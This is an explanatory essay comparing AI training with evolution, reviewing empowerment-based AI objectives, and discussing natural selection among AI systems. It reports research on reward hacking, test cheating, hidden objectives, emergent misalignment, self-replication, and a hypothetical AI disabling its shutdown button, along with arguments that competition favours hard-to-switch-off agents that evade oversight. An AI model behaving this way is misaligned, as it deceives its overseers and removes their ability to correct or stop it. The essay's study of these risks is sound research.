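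Critics replied that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not the number of its copies. Suppose that in an asexual population, carriers of gene A always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everyone around them, so that the number of offspring each animal leaves is halved once all carry it. A still spreads from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 96 generations. By then, animals leave about 55 per cent as many offspring as their ancestors did before A appeared. A gene that put its carriers at a slight disadvantage but helped everyone would disappear.

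One reader objected that, by this standard, a gene that spread to every member of a species while reducing the species from a million animals to ten would be a perfect success. Selection can produce that outcome whether or not anyone calls it a success. Cannell replied that the exact measure did not matter, because humans had done very well by any reasonable one. He also thought that selection among larger groups would work against genes like A, though Williams had already explained why such selection is usually the weaker force.

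The growth of the human population is also weak evidence about what people aim at. Between 1950 and 2024 the population rose from about 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion, while average births per woman fell from nearly five to just over two. The population grew because fewer people died young. People wanted food, medicine and clean water for themselves and their children, and a larger population followed. The AI equivalent would be a system whose own goals happened to benefit us for a time. As for the missing ruins, only one lineage on Earth has developed advanced technology, as far as anyone knows, so there is no record of how such lineages usually fare.

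Cannell's optimism also assumes that many AI systems will share power, so that their partial concern for people adds up. He accepts that the comparison with a whole species fails if one system suddenly takes over.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala objected on different grounds. He argued that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not selection's goal. Which traits selection favours depends on conditions and can reverse. The bacteria described earlier, for example, gain from making a toxin when ordinary strains are common but lose from it when resistant strains are. On this view, people have not abandoned evolution's objective, because selection never consistently pushed them towards one. Engineers, however, can reward the same thing throughout training.

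Sotala accepts the weak form of the analogy, in which a system's behaviour may change by an unknown amount in new conditions. He rejects the claim that human history shows such changes are normally catastrophic. People still seek friends, status, beauty and children, and he thinks an ancient warrior could understand most of what motivates us, even if the warrior found office life disgusting.

Familiar motives can still produce new behaviour. People have always feared disease, and for most of history they could do little about it. Once they understood germs and vaccines, the same fear led them to eradicate smallpox. Someone who had watched only their earlier behaviour would not have predicted an international vaccination campaign. Sotala responds that our ancestors would have cheered, because the old motive had carried over in a way they would recognise and approve of. This is reassuring about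 AI only if we would also approve of the motives that training produces.

His account of selection agrees with the mathematics. As Price complained, the standard of fitness changes from one generation to the next. But even a constant score doesn't determine what a system will learn from it. The reward in the maze never changes, yet the agent may still learn to seek red things.

### Learning within a lifetime

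Natural selection may be the wrong process to compare with training, as the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the breadth of human ability. Byrnes proposed a different set of correspondences.

| In biology | In the evolution analogy | In Byrnes's analogy |
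|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing code |
| The genome | The network's parameters, roughly | The code for learning and for calculating rewards |
| Learning within a lifetime | Part of what the trained system does | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained system behaves | How the trained system behaves |

Byrnes was making a prediction about engineering. People who wanted to build flying machines studied wings and air, rather than breeding generations of machines and keeping those that flew best. Similarly, people invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thought automatic search works best for programs that need little computation to run but are too intricate for a person to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles. He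 expected hard problems of inner alignment under either analogy, and did not conclude that AI would be safe.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, used a similar distinction against Soares's forecast in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Suppose a brain changes slightly twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion changes, while evolution makes one. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of theirs on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Pope argues that this is why human abilities grew so suddenly, and that AI developers have no similar supply of lost learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps and deleting the result before making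 a single adjustment.

Pope still thought AI could advance very quickly, for example if AI systems began to do AI research or collect their own training data. But he expected this to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and pointed out that researchers can experiment with both ways of speeding up AI.

He also argued that each person starts learning afresh, so a hunter-gatherer and an accountant are the results of two training runs on different data, not one system trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Their differences therefore tell us little about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

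That point is mostly fair, but conditions also change within a person's lifetime. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within five years millions of women who had grown up without it were using it to separate sex from reproduction. Their case fits the older analogy fairly well. But reproduction may never have been the aim of their desires, so the case shows only that the same desires had new effects.

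Another reason evolution could hardly have made people want fitness is that our ancestors had no concept of it. They therefore didn't differ in how much they valued it, which left selection nothing to act on. Hubinger and colleagues added that early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread, so the genome would have had to supply the whole idea. The genome is also small for that task, with about three billion letters compared with roughly a hundred trillion connections in an adult brain. These obstacles are mostly absent in AI training, which adjusts a network's parameters directly, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. But a model that can represent its developers' wishes can also represent its training score, and it may come to pursue the wishes, the score, or neither.

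The mismatch remains when training is compared with human learning. The brain has signals that reinforce whatever behaviour preceded them, but people do not simply maximise those signals. Pope himself observed that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them overwhelming pleasure but killed someone they loved. He considers this mismatch milder than the one between human values and evolutionary fitness, because people usually value things similar to those they have found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them, however powerful he becomes.

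In a January 2025 review, Byrnes still considered human evolution a poor analogy, but he took seriously the fear that a system's abilities could improve faster than its alignment once it learns by itself. The argument for this fear does not depend on evolution. Such a system can test whether a new idea works, much as an engineer can see whether an engine runs, but it has no comparable way to check whether its aims are still the ones its designers wanted.

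### Breeding for friendliness

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that training is more like animal breeding, in which breeders select for traits they want, than natural selection. He thought that if people had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite probably show both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful and the smartest of the friendly people took over the work, the breeding might continue to succeed far beyond present human abilities.

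A long-running Russian experiment supports part of this. Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, choosing parents by testing how they responded to people. Lyudmila Trut reported in 1999 that the tamest class, foxes that whimpered for attention and licked their handlers, made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation and 35 per cent of the twentieth. A fox could have passed the tests by merely tolerating people, but many sought people out.

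The foxes are a second case of selection producing creatures with desires, and this time the desires were close to what the selector wanted. But Belyaev's test measured something very close to the quality he wanted, and no fox understood the test. Testing an AI system for honesty is harder, because an answer that only sounds honest may score as well as an honest one.

The examples of people and foxes point in opposite directions, so we can't use the analogy to estimate how often training will go wrong. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on it to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all wars, when reports from the battlefield are available. Direct evidence about AI systems, however poor, is better than the analogy.

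### What trained systems pursue

The maze shows what direct evidence would require. Suppose three agents have different goals and, in one test, they also find a grey switch that raises the reward counter.

| What the agent wants | Red door, as in training | Blue door and red ball | Grey switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Ignores it |
| Red things | Goes to the door | Goes to the ball | Ignores it |
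| Reward | Goes to the door | Goes to the door, if doors still bring reward | Presses it |

All three behave alike during training, so a researcher can tell them apart only by creating situations in which their aims conflict, as Dickinson did when he made a rat's reward unattractive.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran the equivalent of the blue-door test in 2022. They trained agents on a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin, which was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and skilfully reached the end of the level, so they were pursuing something other than their score. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

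Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built something close to the agent that wants reward in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of the programs that score AI systems, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It had learned to do whatever it predicted would score well. Because the researchers produced this result on purpose, it shows that a model can pursue its score, but not how often this happens by accident.

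In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues used less elaborate training, fine-tuning models on about a thousand harmless examples of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model might, for example, fill a poem with the words that a grader is counting. The fine-tuned models then sought high scores in new settings. When asked to choose who would grade their work, they tended to prefer graders who knew less. This too looks like pursuit of the score, since choosing a lenient grader could raise a model's score without improving its work.

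Ordinary commercial training can have similar results. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood the task.

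METR was testing o3, not training it, so a higher score could not change the model's parameters. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that o3 was pursuing its score. At most, it shows that training had given o3 a tendency to make the measured result look good, and that this tendency persisted when no reward depended on it. Similarly, people enjoy the taste of a sweetener even when it has no calories.

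Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured this tendency more directly in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time in one version. Stricter instructions cut its cheating to about 1 per cent on a set of short problems, but left it at more than half on repairs to larger programs. When the researchers gave models a way to stop and report the contradiction, OpenAI's models cheated much less. An agent whose only goal was to pass would have ignored that option. GPT-5 seems to have been responding partly to the tests and partly to what it inferred the user would accept.

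Learning to cheat on some tasks can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about methods of cheating, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those methods would work. As it learned to cheat, it also began to express harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and, in some tests, act to weaken human oversight, though none of this earned it any reward on the programming tasks.

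The researchers then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Both models had learned to get the same reward in the same way, but presumably only the one that cheated against instructions had learned to act like someone who breaks rules. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a score does not determine what a system will pursue.

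Jan Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern without using any reward. Their study, published in Nature in 2026, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security, even though the code was the same. Beyond the kind of error the maze agent could make, mistaking a colour for a door, a language model can infer what kind of character it is supposed to be, which has no obvious parallel in evolution.

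In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problems many times and separated consistent errors from those that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied. A system that reliably pursued the wrong objective should tend to repeat the same mistakes, so this finding is a reason for caution about attributing any single objective to such models. They may still have a steady aim that they pursue unreliably.

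## 2020 to 2026: giving AI the goal of widening human options

Training may give an AI system a goal its developers didn't intend, and developers may also find it hard to specify the goal they do intend. People want different things, and one person may want different things at 20 and at 60. But nearly everyone can use good health, money, knowledge and freedom of movement. Several researchers have therefore proposed that an AI need not learn what people want if it increases their ability to get it. This proposal is about what engineers should build, so it could be right even if neither evolution nor people aim at future freedom.

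### Early experiments with helpers

In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which a pilot fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. They added a copilot program that could override the pilot's controls. They trained it with a reward based partly on success in the game and partly on the pilot's empowerment, meaning how much the pilot's actions could influence what happened next.

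When the two rewards were suitably balanced, the copilot steadied the craft and pilots landed more successfully. But a reader of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* pointed out that when empowerment counted for too much, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing was the purpose of the flight, but it lowered the empowerment score because a landed craft can't go in as many directions as one in the air. Cannell, who wrote the essay, attributed this to the game ending too soon. A real pilot who kept hovering would run out of fuel, while one who landed safely might have years of activity ahead.

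Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques found a similar problem in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They trained a helper to increase the number of states that another program, the leader, could reach. The helper had no information about the leader's reward. According to *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, it learned to open a door for the leader. If it planned far enough ahead, it also learned to move aside so that the leader could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel, but with a shorter planning horizon it blocked the leader.

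This is because a helper that looks two steps ahead will treat entering a tunnel one cell wide as a loss, whatever lies at the other end. The agent on the open grid described earlier could reach 13 cells within two steps, but in the tunnel it could reach only five. In a game of tag, where helpers had to keep the leader from being caught, those trained to widen the leader's choices did better than those trained directly on the task. Cannell thought this was because the first group received more frequent feedback.

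### Cannell's argument

Cannell's 2022 essay began its general case with evolution. He took the brain's fastest rhythms to be about 100 cycles a second, which gives roughly 100 billion cycles between birth and age 32, when he assumed a person would reproduce. He argued that a 20-watt brain could not choose each action by working out its effect on descendants so far in the future, so brains had to evolve to pursue a nearer target.

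Cannell thought that target was mostly empowerment. Someone with health, skills and allies has more options and usually a better chance of having children. He explained curiosity, fun and the desire for status as ways of gaining empowerment or as approximations to it. The main exceptions were sexual attraction and the feelings that bind people to their families and allies.

He then appealed to instrumental convergence, the idea that most long-term plans start by gaining knowledge, resources and security. He argued that an AI that gave people these things would serve their plans without a detailed model of their values. Cannell also thought that the values furthest from empowerment were the most likely to change, so building today's version of them into a powerful AI could be disastrous. He concluded that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us".

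He argued that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Both would predict possible futures and estimate how much empowerment someone had in each, and they would differ only in whose empowerment they tried to raise. He accepted that people could not easily tell the two apart from what they said or did, because both would begin by gathering knowledge and resources.

The argument from evolution shows that brains need more immediate targets than reproduction, but not that they need a single general one. Thirst, fear of heights and a taste for sugar are also more immediate targets, and are much easier to compute. The appeal to convergence is incomplete too, because it covers only some of the agent's choices. In the fork described earlier, most rankings of the four outcomes favour the branch that leads to three of them. But once the agent reaches the junction, it has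 to choose one of the three, and counting options no longer helps it decide.

### Saving and never spending

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Steven Byrnes argued that children and animals play and explore long before they have any reason to think it will give them more options. Evolution may have favoured fun because it tends to increase those options, but people want fun for its own sake. An AI whose only goal was to empower us would therefore pursue different things for us than we want for ourselves.

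Cannell answered that evolution had built approximations, with empowerment standing in for fitness, and curiosity and fun standing in for empowerment. He didn't imagine infants calculating their future options. This makes his history more plausible, but it also supports Byrnes's point about values. A person may enjoy play, like the taste of sugar, without caring about the benefit that led the enjoyment to evolve.

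Another reader, Charlie Steiner, feared that an AI with the goal of making him powerful would disregard what he wanted the power for. It would even oppose his using the power, since that might use it up. The AI would do best by persuading or altering him to want power for its own sake. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill to the ocean, where it keeps no trace of which river it came from. A kind person and a sadist could likewise end up with the same goal, despite starting with different values.

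Suppose a woman wants to spend £2,000 of her £10,000 on a trip. An AI that scores every decision by the options she will have a year later may advise her to keep the money. The next year it may give the same advice, because it will again be looking a year ahead. Unless the trip adds to her options in some other way, taking it will never raise the AI's score.

Cannell agreed that empowerment favours saving over spending. He proposed that an AI should learn people's ordinary wishes for the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". The share left to empowerment depends on how patient people are. The next ten years account for about a tenth of the total weight of the future if each year matters 1 per cent less than the one before, and about two thirds if each matters 10 per cent less.

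He also thought that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when people pay for an evening with friends and strengthen their friendships. He answered Steiner's fear by arguing that an AI more capable than people could create wealth for them more easily than it could turn them into better earners. The AI would have to preserve their identity, he said, because otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. It would also give them power over itself.

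In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell suggested that an AI could aim to maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date, such as 2048, regardless of how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would remove the problem of endless saving. It would not help anyone who had a good reason to spend before the chosen date. Having the AI also learn people's wishes would help, but designers would again have to find out what people want. They might only have to do so for the near future, where they can check their guesses sooner.

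Some people also choose to give up options permanently. One reader mentioned protesters who have themselves tied to trees, and another asked what the AI would do if she eventually decided to die. Cannell thought a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, because most people who want to die would rather be free of their suffering. A third reader replied that several countries allow euthanasia. An AI that always preserved options would settle this moral disagreement in Cannell's favour without considering anyone's reasons.

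### An assistant that stops at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea over minutes instead of a lifetime. A programmer may need a few routine lines to open and read a file before she has to decide how to handle missing entries. The method uses a language model's uncertainty to find such decisions. The assistant learns to write the predictable code and then stop, so the programmer reaches the decision sooner and makes it herself.

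The training signal comes from existing text, so nobody has to rate the assistant's answers. In a trial, 18 people preferred the assistant to a comparison system 78 per cent of the time, and the assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The trial was small and shows mainly that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less. A model's uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. If programmers often store passwords insecurely, the model may predict the insecure code confidently and write it without stopping.

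One reason *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives for not relying on human ratings is that people's values change. With its method, a programmer can change her mind about how her program handles missing entries without anyone retraining the assistant. But the method helps one user at a time and has no rule for cases where her program harms someone else.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

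Even for one person, the usual definition of empowerment can count options that the person has no way to use. One of Cannell's readers imagined a box that encrypts everything a person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action would have a different effect, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but she could not use the box to get anything she wanted. Cannell noted that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple calculation of empowerment counts that wealth as within reach, although nobody could work out what to type.

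Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person could actually attain. A goal is any set of states of the world that she might want to bring about. For each goal, the AI estimates *V*, the probability that she would succeed if she pursued it, given her habits, her mistakes and what she expects other people to do. Her power in bits is then

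power = log₂ Σ *V*²

where the sum covers all her possible goals. A drinks machine that reliably supplies either of two drinks gives her log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. One that offers four drinks but supplies the one she asked for only half the time gives her log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The squaring favours reliability, and designers can strengthen or weaken this preference by using a different exponent.

The AI does not estimate which goal the person has now, and its calculation allows her goals to change at any time. If she changes her mind, the AI needs no correction, as long as her new goal was on the list. Cannell's version likewise treats a person's future values as uncertain and uses empowerment to prepare for many of them. Byrnes objected that people also care how their values change and would not accept just any replacement. Heitzig and Potham's list doesn't address this objection, because it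 gives a goal she would now find repugnant the same weight as one she cherishes.

They tested the measure in a simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot did not know the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This result is more encouraging than the blocked tunnel, but the simulated world was tiny and had only one person in it.

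*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives nearly the same measure from a list of axioms and works out what an AI using it would probably do. For instance, the AI would not offer as many choices as possible, because people make more mistakes with long menus. A person might pick the item she wants from a menu of *k* items with probability 20/(20 + *k* − 1), which falls as *k* grows.

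| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

The best length is 19 items, although she would then get the wrong item almost half the time. Many people would prefer a shorter menu. Cubing *V* instead of squaring it would reduce the best length to about ten items and raise her chance of getting the right one to about 70 per cent, so the AI's behaviour depends heavily on an exponent that designers have to choose.

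The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong command one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the AI obeys at once, her ability to command it has a value of 0.89, where 1 would be immediate and certain success. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because she is more likely to make a mistake in confirming and have to start again.

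Other predictions are less reassuring. If the AI had a button that paused it and another that destroyed it, it would usually disable the destroy button, because using it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. It would leave the pause button working unless it expected people to use either button too often or considered its own help too valuable. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether disabling the buttons is undesirable, because the AI would do so only when this increased human power as the AI measures it. But people most need the buttons when the AI's measurements are wrong, and an AI that greatly overestimated its usefulness would have a reason to disable both.

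### Influence that is no use to anyone

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the older measure and the newer one are related. Between them they placed a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They showed that

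minimum implied by capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

If a person has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90 per cent of the time, goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits, so her empowerment is too. The proof assumes that no course of events satisfies both goals and that the observer initially considers them equally likely.

They showed that the reverse doesn't hold by comparing two ways an assistant could help someone over three steps. In the first, she can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but the switches affect nothing she wants. She can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, she can attain one of four goals, at any one of the three steps, or do nothing. That allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the switches instead of the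 goals.

Goal revelation can also mislead. If a machine serves coffee whenever someone asks for tea, and tea whenever she asks for coffee, an observer can still tell from the cup what she wanted. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would therefore have no reason to prefer a machine that worked properly. The person would presumably learn to ask for the other drink, but the proof keeps her behaviour fixed.

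Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. The same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance. The assistant would still often choose a different state depending on which measure it used. The environments also contained no useless switches or swapped drinks, and the measures could agree much less often in environments that do.

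They suggest using a related formula to check whether people are losing power to a system already in use. Suppose users each pursue one of ten goals and succeed in 80 per cent of sessions, while an average session satisfies two of the ten goals, intended or not. The formula then guarantees a minimum of 1.2 bits of goal revelation. If success fell to 50 per cent, the guaranteed minimum would fall to 0.3 bits. To use the formula, a company would have to know what each user was trying to achieve. The analysis covers one person, whose goal may change between sessions but not during one. They do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective for an AI.

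### Conflicts between people

An assistant that moves boxes out of one person's way may block someone else with them. Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner studied this kind of conflict in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), using small simulated worlds with more than one person. They found that an assistant trained to empower one person could significantly reduce another's influence and rewards. Training it to empower both reduced the harm, but the first person then received less reward.

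In replies to readers of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggested that an AI might empower humanity as a whole, perhaps by treating it as one coordinated agent, but he was not sure this would work. One difficulty is that a group can have great influence over its future even when a dictator makes every decision, so an AI that measured only the group's influence would have no reason to oppose dictatorship.

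Heitzig and Potham instead calculate each person's power separately and combine the results in a way that gives most weight to those with least. If *X* is the number of goals a person can reliably attain, the basic version of their rule ranks situations by

score = −Σ 1/*X*

where the sum covers everyone. If two people can each attain two goals, the score is −½ − ½ = −1. Suppose the AI takes away one person's last choice, leaving her with a single attainable goal, and gives the other person a million. The score falls to −1.000001, so no gain to the second person can justify the first one's loss.

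This protection can fail when just two other people gain enough options. With three people who can each attain two goals, the score is −1.5. If one loses her last choice, leaving her with one goal, and the other two rise to ten goals each, the score improves to −1.2, so the AI would favour the change. According to the 2026 version, a rule that uses 1/*X*^*ξ* in place of 1/*X* protects a person's last choice against gains to as many as 2^*ξ* − 1 others who each start with two goals. To protect one person against everyone else on Earth, *ξ* would have to be about 33. The term for someone with two attainable goals would then be about 650,000 times as large as the term for someone with three, so the AI would attend almost only to the people with the fewest options. The axioms do not determine *ξ*, so designers would have to choose it.

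The rule also leads the AI to divide money or other resources equally, unless a larger share brings sharply increasing returns. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise that it would also make the AI reluctant to supply weapons. They acknowledge that the AI might mislead people about one another's likely behaviour if the false beliefs helped them coordinate. They leave the question of how people affect one another's power for later work. For example, two neighbours with equal savings may have equal power by the measure today, even if one plans to spend her savings on a holiday and the other plans to buy the only road to the first neighbour's house.

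## 2023 to 2026: natural selection among AI systems

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a local newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He imagined machines evolving until they ruled over people. He thought they would still "treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on animals. But dependence doesn't guarantee kind treatment, since people also depend on hens they keep in cages. Butler himself ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

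In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) find a gap in Butler's conjecture. An AI system that depends on people for everything might still gain no advantage over its rivals by helping them. If its work makes people richer, they may spend the money on more copies of every system, including those that did nothing for them. Selection favours helpful systems only if they leave more copies than the others. So even if designers give an AI the goal of widening human options, systems with other goals may become more common.

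### Hendrycks on selfish machines

The best-known case that natural selection will act on AI systems is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. It starts from Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities, new versions resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some versions spread more than others. These conditions don't require biological reproduction. For example, Google's Chrome browser displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology behind Chrome. Price's equation, too, requires only some resemblance between one generation and the next.

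Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have "more options", as Hendrycks puts it, and will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is profitable. Other companies then copy the more profitable design. Hendrycks expects competition to favour other traits in the same way, such as merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off and acquiring influence. Companies that check their agents' work carefully will fall behind those that don't, so human oversight will decrease. Once AI systems design their own successors, the least constrained systems may change fastest.

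Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Lions kill cubs fathered by other males without wanting to spread their genes, and AI systems likewise "need not intend to maximize their fitness". Fitness could still become an AI's goal. Unlike our ancestors, a language model can represent the idea of fitness, and it could work out which systems people copy. If systems that aimed at being copied left more copies than systems with narrower aims, selection would favour that aim. The argument about selfish behaviour doesn't depend on AI systems having this aim.

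Having more options helps agents spread only if using those options leads to more copies. Suppose less scrupulous agents gain 2 per cent more copies than law-abiding ones in an ordinary year, but one year in twenty a scandal leads companies to withdraw half of the less scrupulous agents. Over twenty years, their numbers relative to the law-abiding agents change by a factor of 1.02¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.73, so they lose ground. If their yearly advantage were 4 per cent, they would come out slightly ahead. Whether selection favours crime therefore depends partly on how often people detect it and how they respond.

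Some technologists would welcome a future that belonged to machines. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sees humans as a small part of a scheme that is "leading the universe from lower complexity towards higher complexity". Spencer held a similar view in the 1850s. Hendrycks replies that such views confuse evolution with progress. Competing species put a lot of resources into developing claws, shells and toxins, yet often end up no better off than their ancestors, and competing AI systems might do the same.

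### Domesticated machines

In 2025 the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be very unlike evolution in the wild. When people with foresight decide which systems to keep and how to change them, they can select for obedience and gentleness, as Belyaev did with his foxes. On this view, AI development resembles domestication, and even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines.

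According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry considers natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfishness, in computers as well as in living things. He finds instrumental convergence a much less convincing reason to fear AI, because it relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls that argument weak and speculative. Human Progress's summary of his views adds that people should avoid creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. So he and Hendrycks largely agree about what such an environment would do, but disagree about whether companies competing for customers already provide one.

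Domestic animals offer some support to both sides. Dogs are much safer companions than wolves, but breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because buyers liked flat faces. A market selects for what buyers notice. If users give higher ratings to an assistant that flatters them, a company that keeps its highest-rated models may end up with models that flatter, even if nobody there wanted that. Breeders also have to stay in control of breeding, and developers could lose that control if AI systems design their own successors.

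### A new kind of evolutionary unit

Selection might also act on people and AI together. Paul Rainey, who helped run the experiment with lineages of mat-building bacteria, considered this possibility with Michael Hochberg in 2025. In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on AI that can evolve. According to Lo and Zhao, both teams consider whether the relationship between people and AI could become another major transition, like the eight that Szathmáry identified with Maynard Smith. In one of the two scenarios that Müller and his colleagues examine, people select AI systems as breeders select animals.

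The mitochondria in our cells show what such a transition can involve. They descend from free-living bacteria but now divide inside cells and pass from mother to child. When two partners can reproduce only together, selection tends to favour cooperation, because anything that stops one from reproducing also stops the other. People and AI systems are far from this point. A company can make a thousand copies of a model overnight without its users having any more children, and can delete the model without harming those users. People might also lose their freedom by joining with AI systems, as *Buchnera* lost the ability to live outside aphids.

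### Copying, variation and self-design so far

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two language models could copy themselves when given suitable tools and told to set up a separate running copy. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90 per cent. But the models were following instructions, and people still decide how many copies of a commercial model to run. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported using roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

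In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied variation among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share their work. They traced which models developers had adapted from which others. Related models resembled one another, as relatives do in biology, but two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would not produce this pattern, which suggests that developers were changing their models in similar directions.

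AI systems have also begun to design themselves. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program but not the language model inside it. It kept an archive of earlier versions and sometimes built on weaker ones. Its success rate on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In April 2026 Harris wrote that AI systems play a substantial and increasing part in designing the next generation.

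AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions, although people do most of the selecting. Lo and Zhao count each round of training and release as a generation and estimate that each takes three months to a year. That gives 25 to 120 AI generations for each human one. Hendrycks imagines a future in which AI systems modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

### Harris's tree of programs

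A mutation usually changes a living thing slightly, and a later mutation can reverse it. A program that writes its own successor may change almost everything in one step, and its descendants are very unlikely to return to the old design. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a tree that grows in one direction. Each program has some probability of producing each possible successor. People do not control these probabilities, but they decide how much computing power to give a program's successors, and that amount is the program's fitness.

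In this model, a family of programs grows each generation by a factor equal to its members' average fitness. Harris calls the family's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent. If a family's exponent stays below that of the whole population, its share of the population shrinks towards zero, however well the family does at first.

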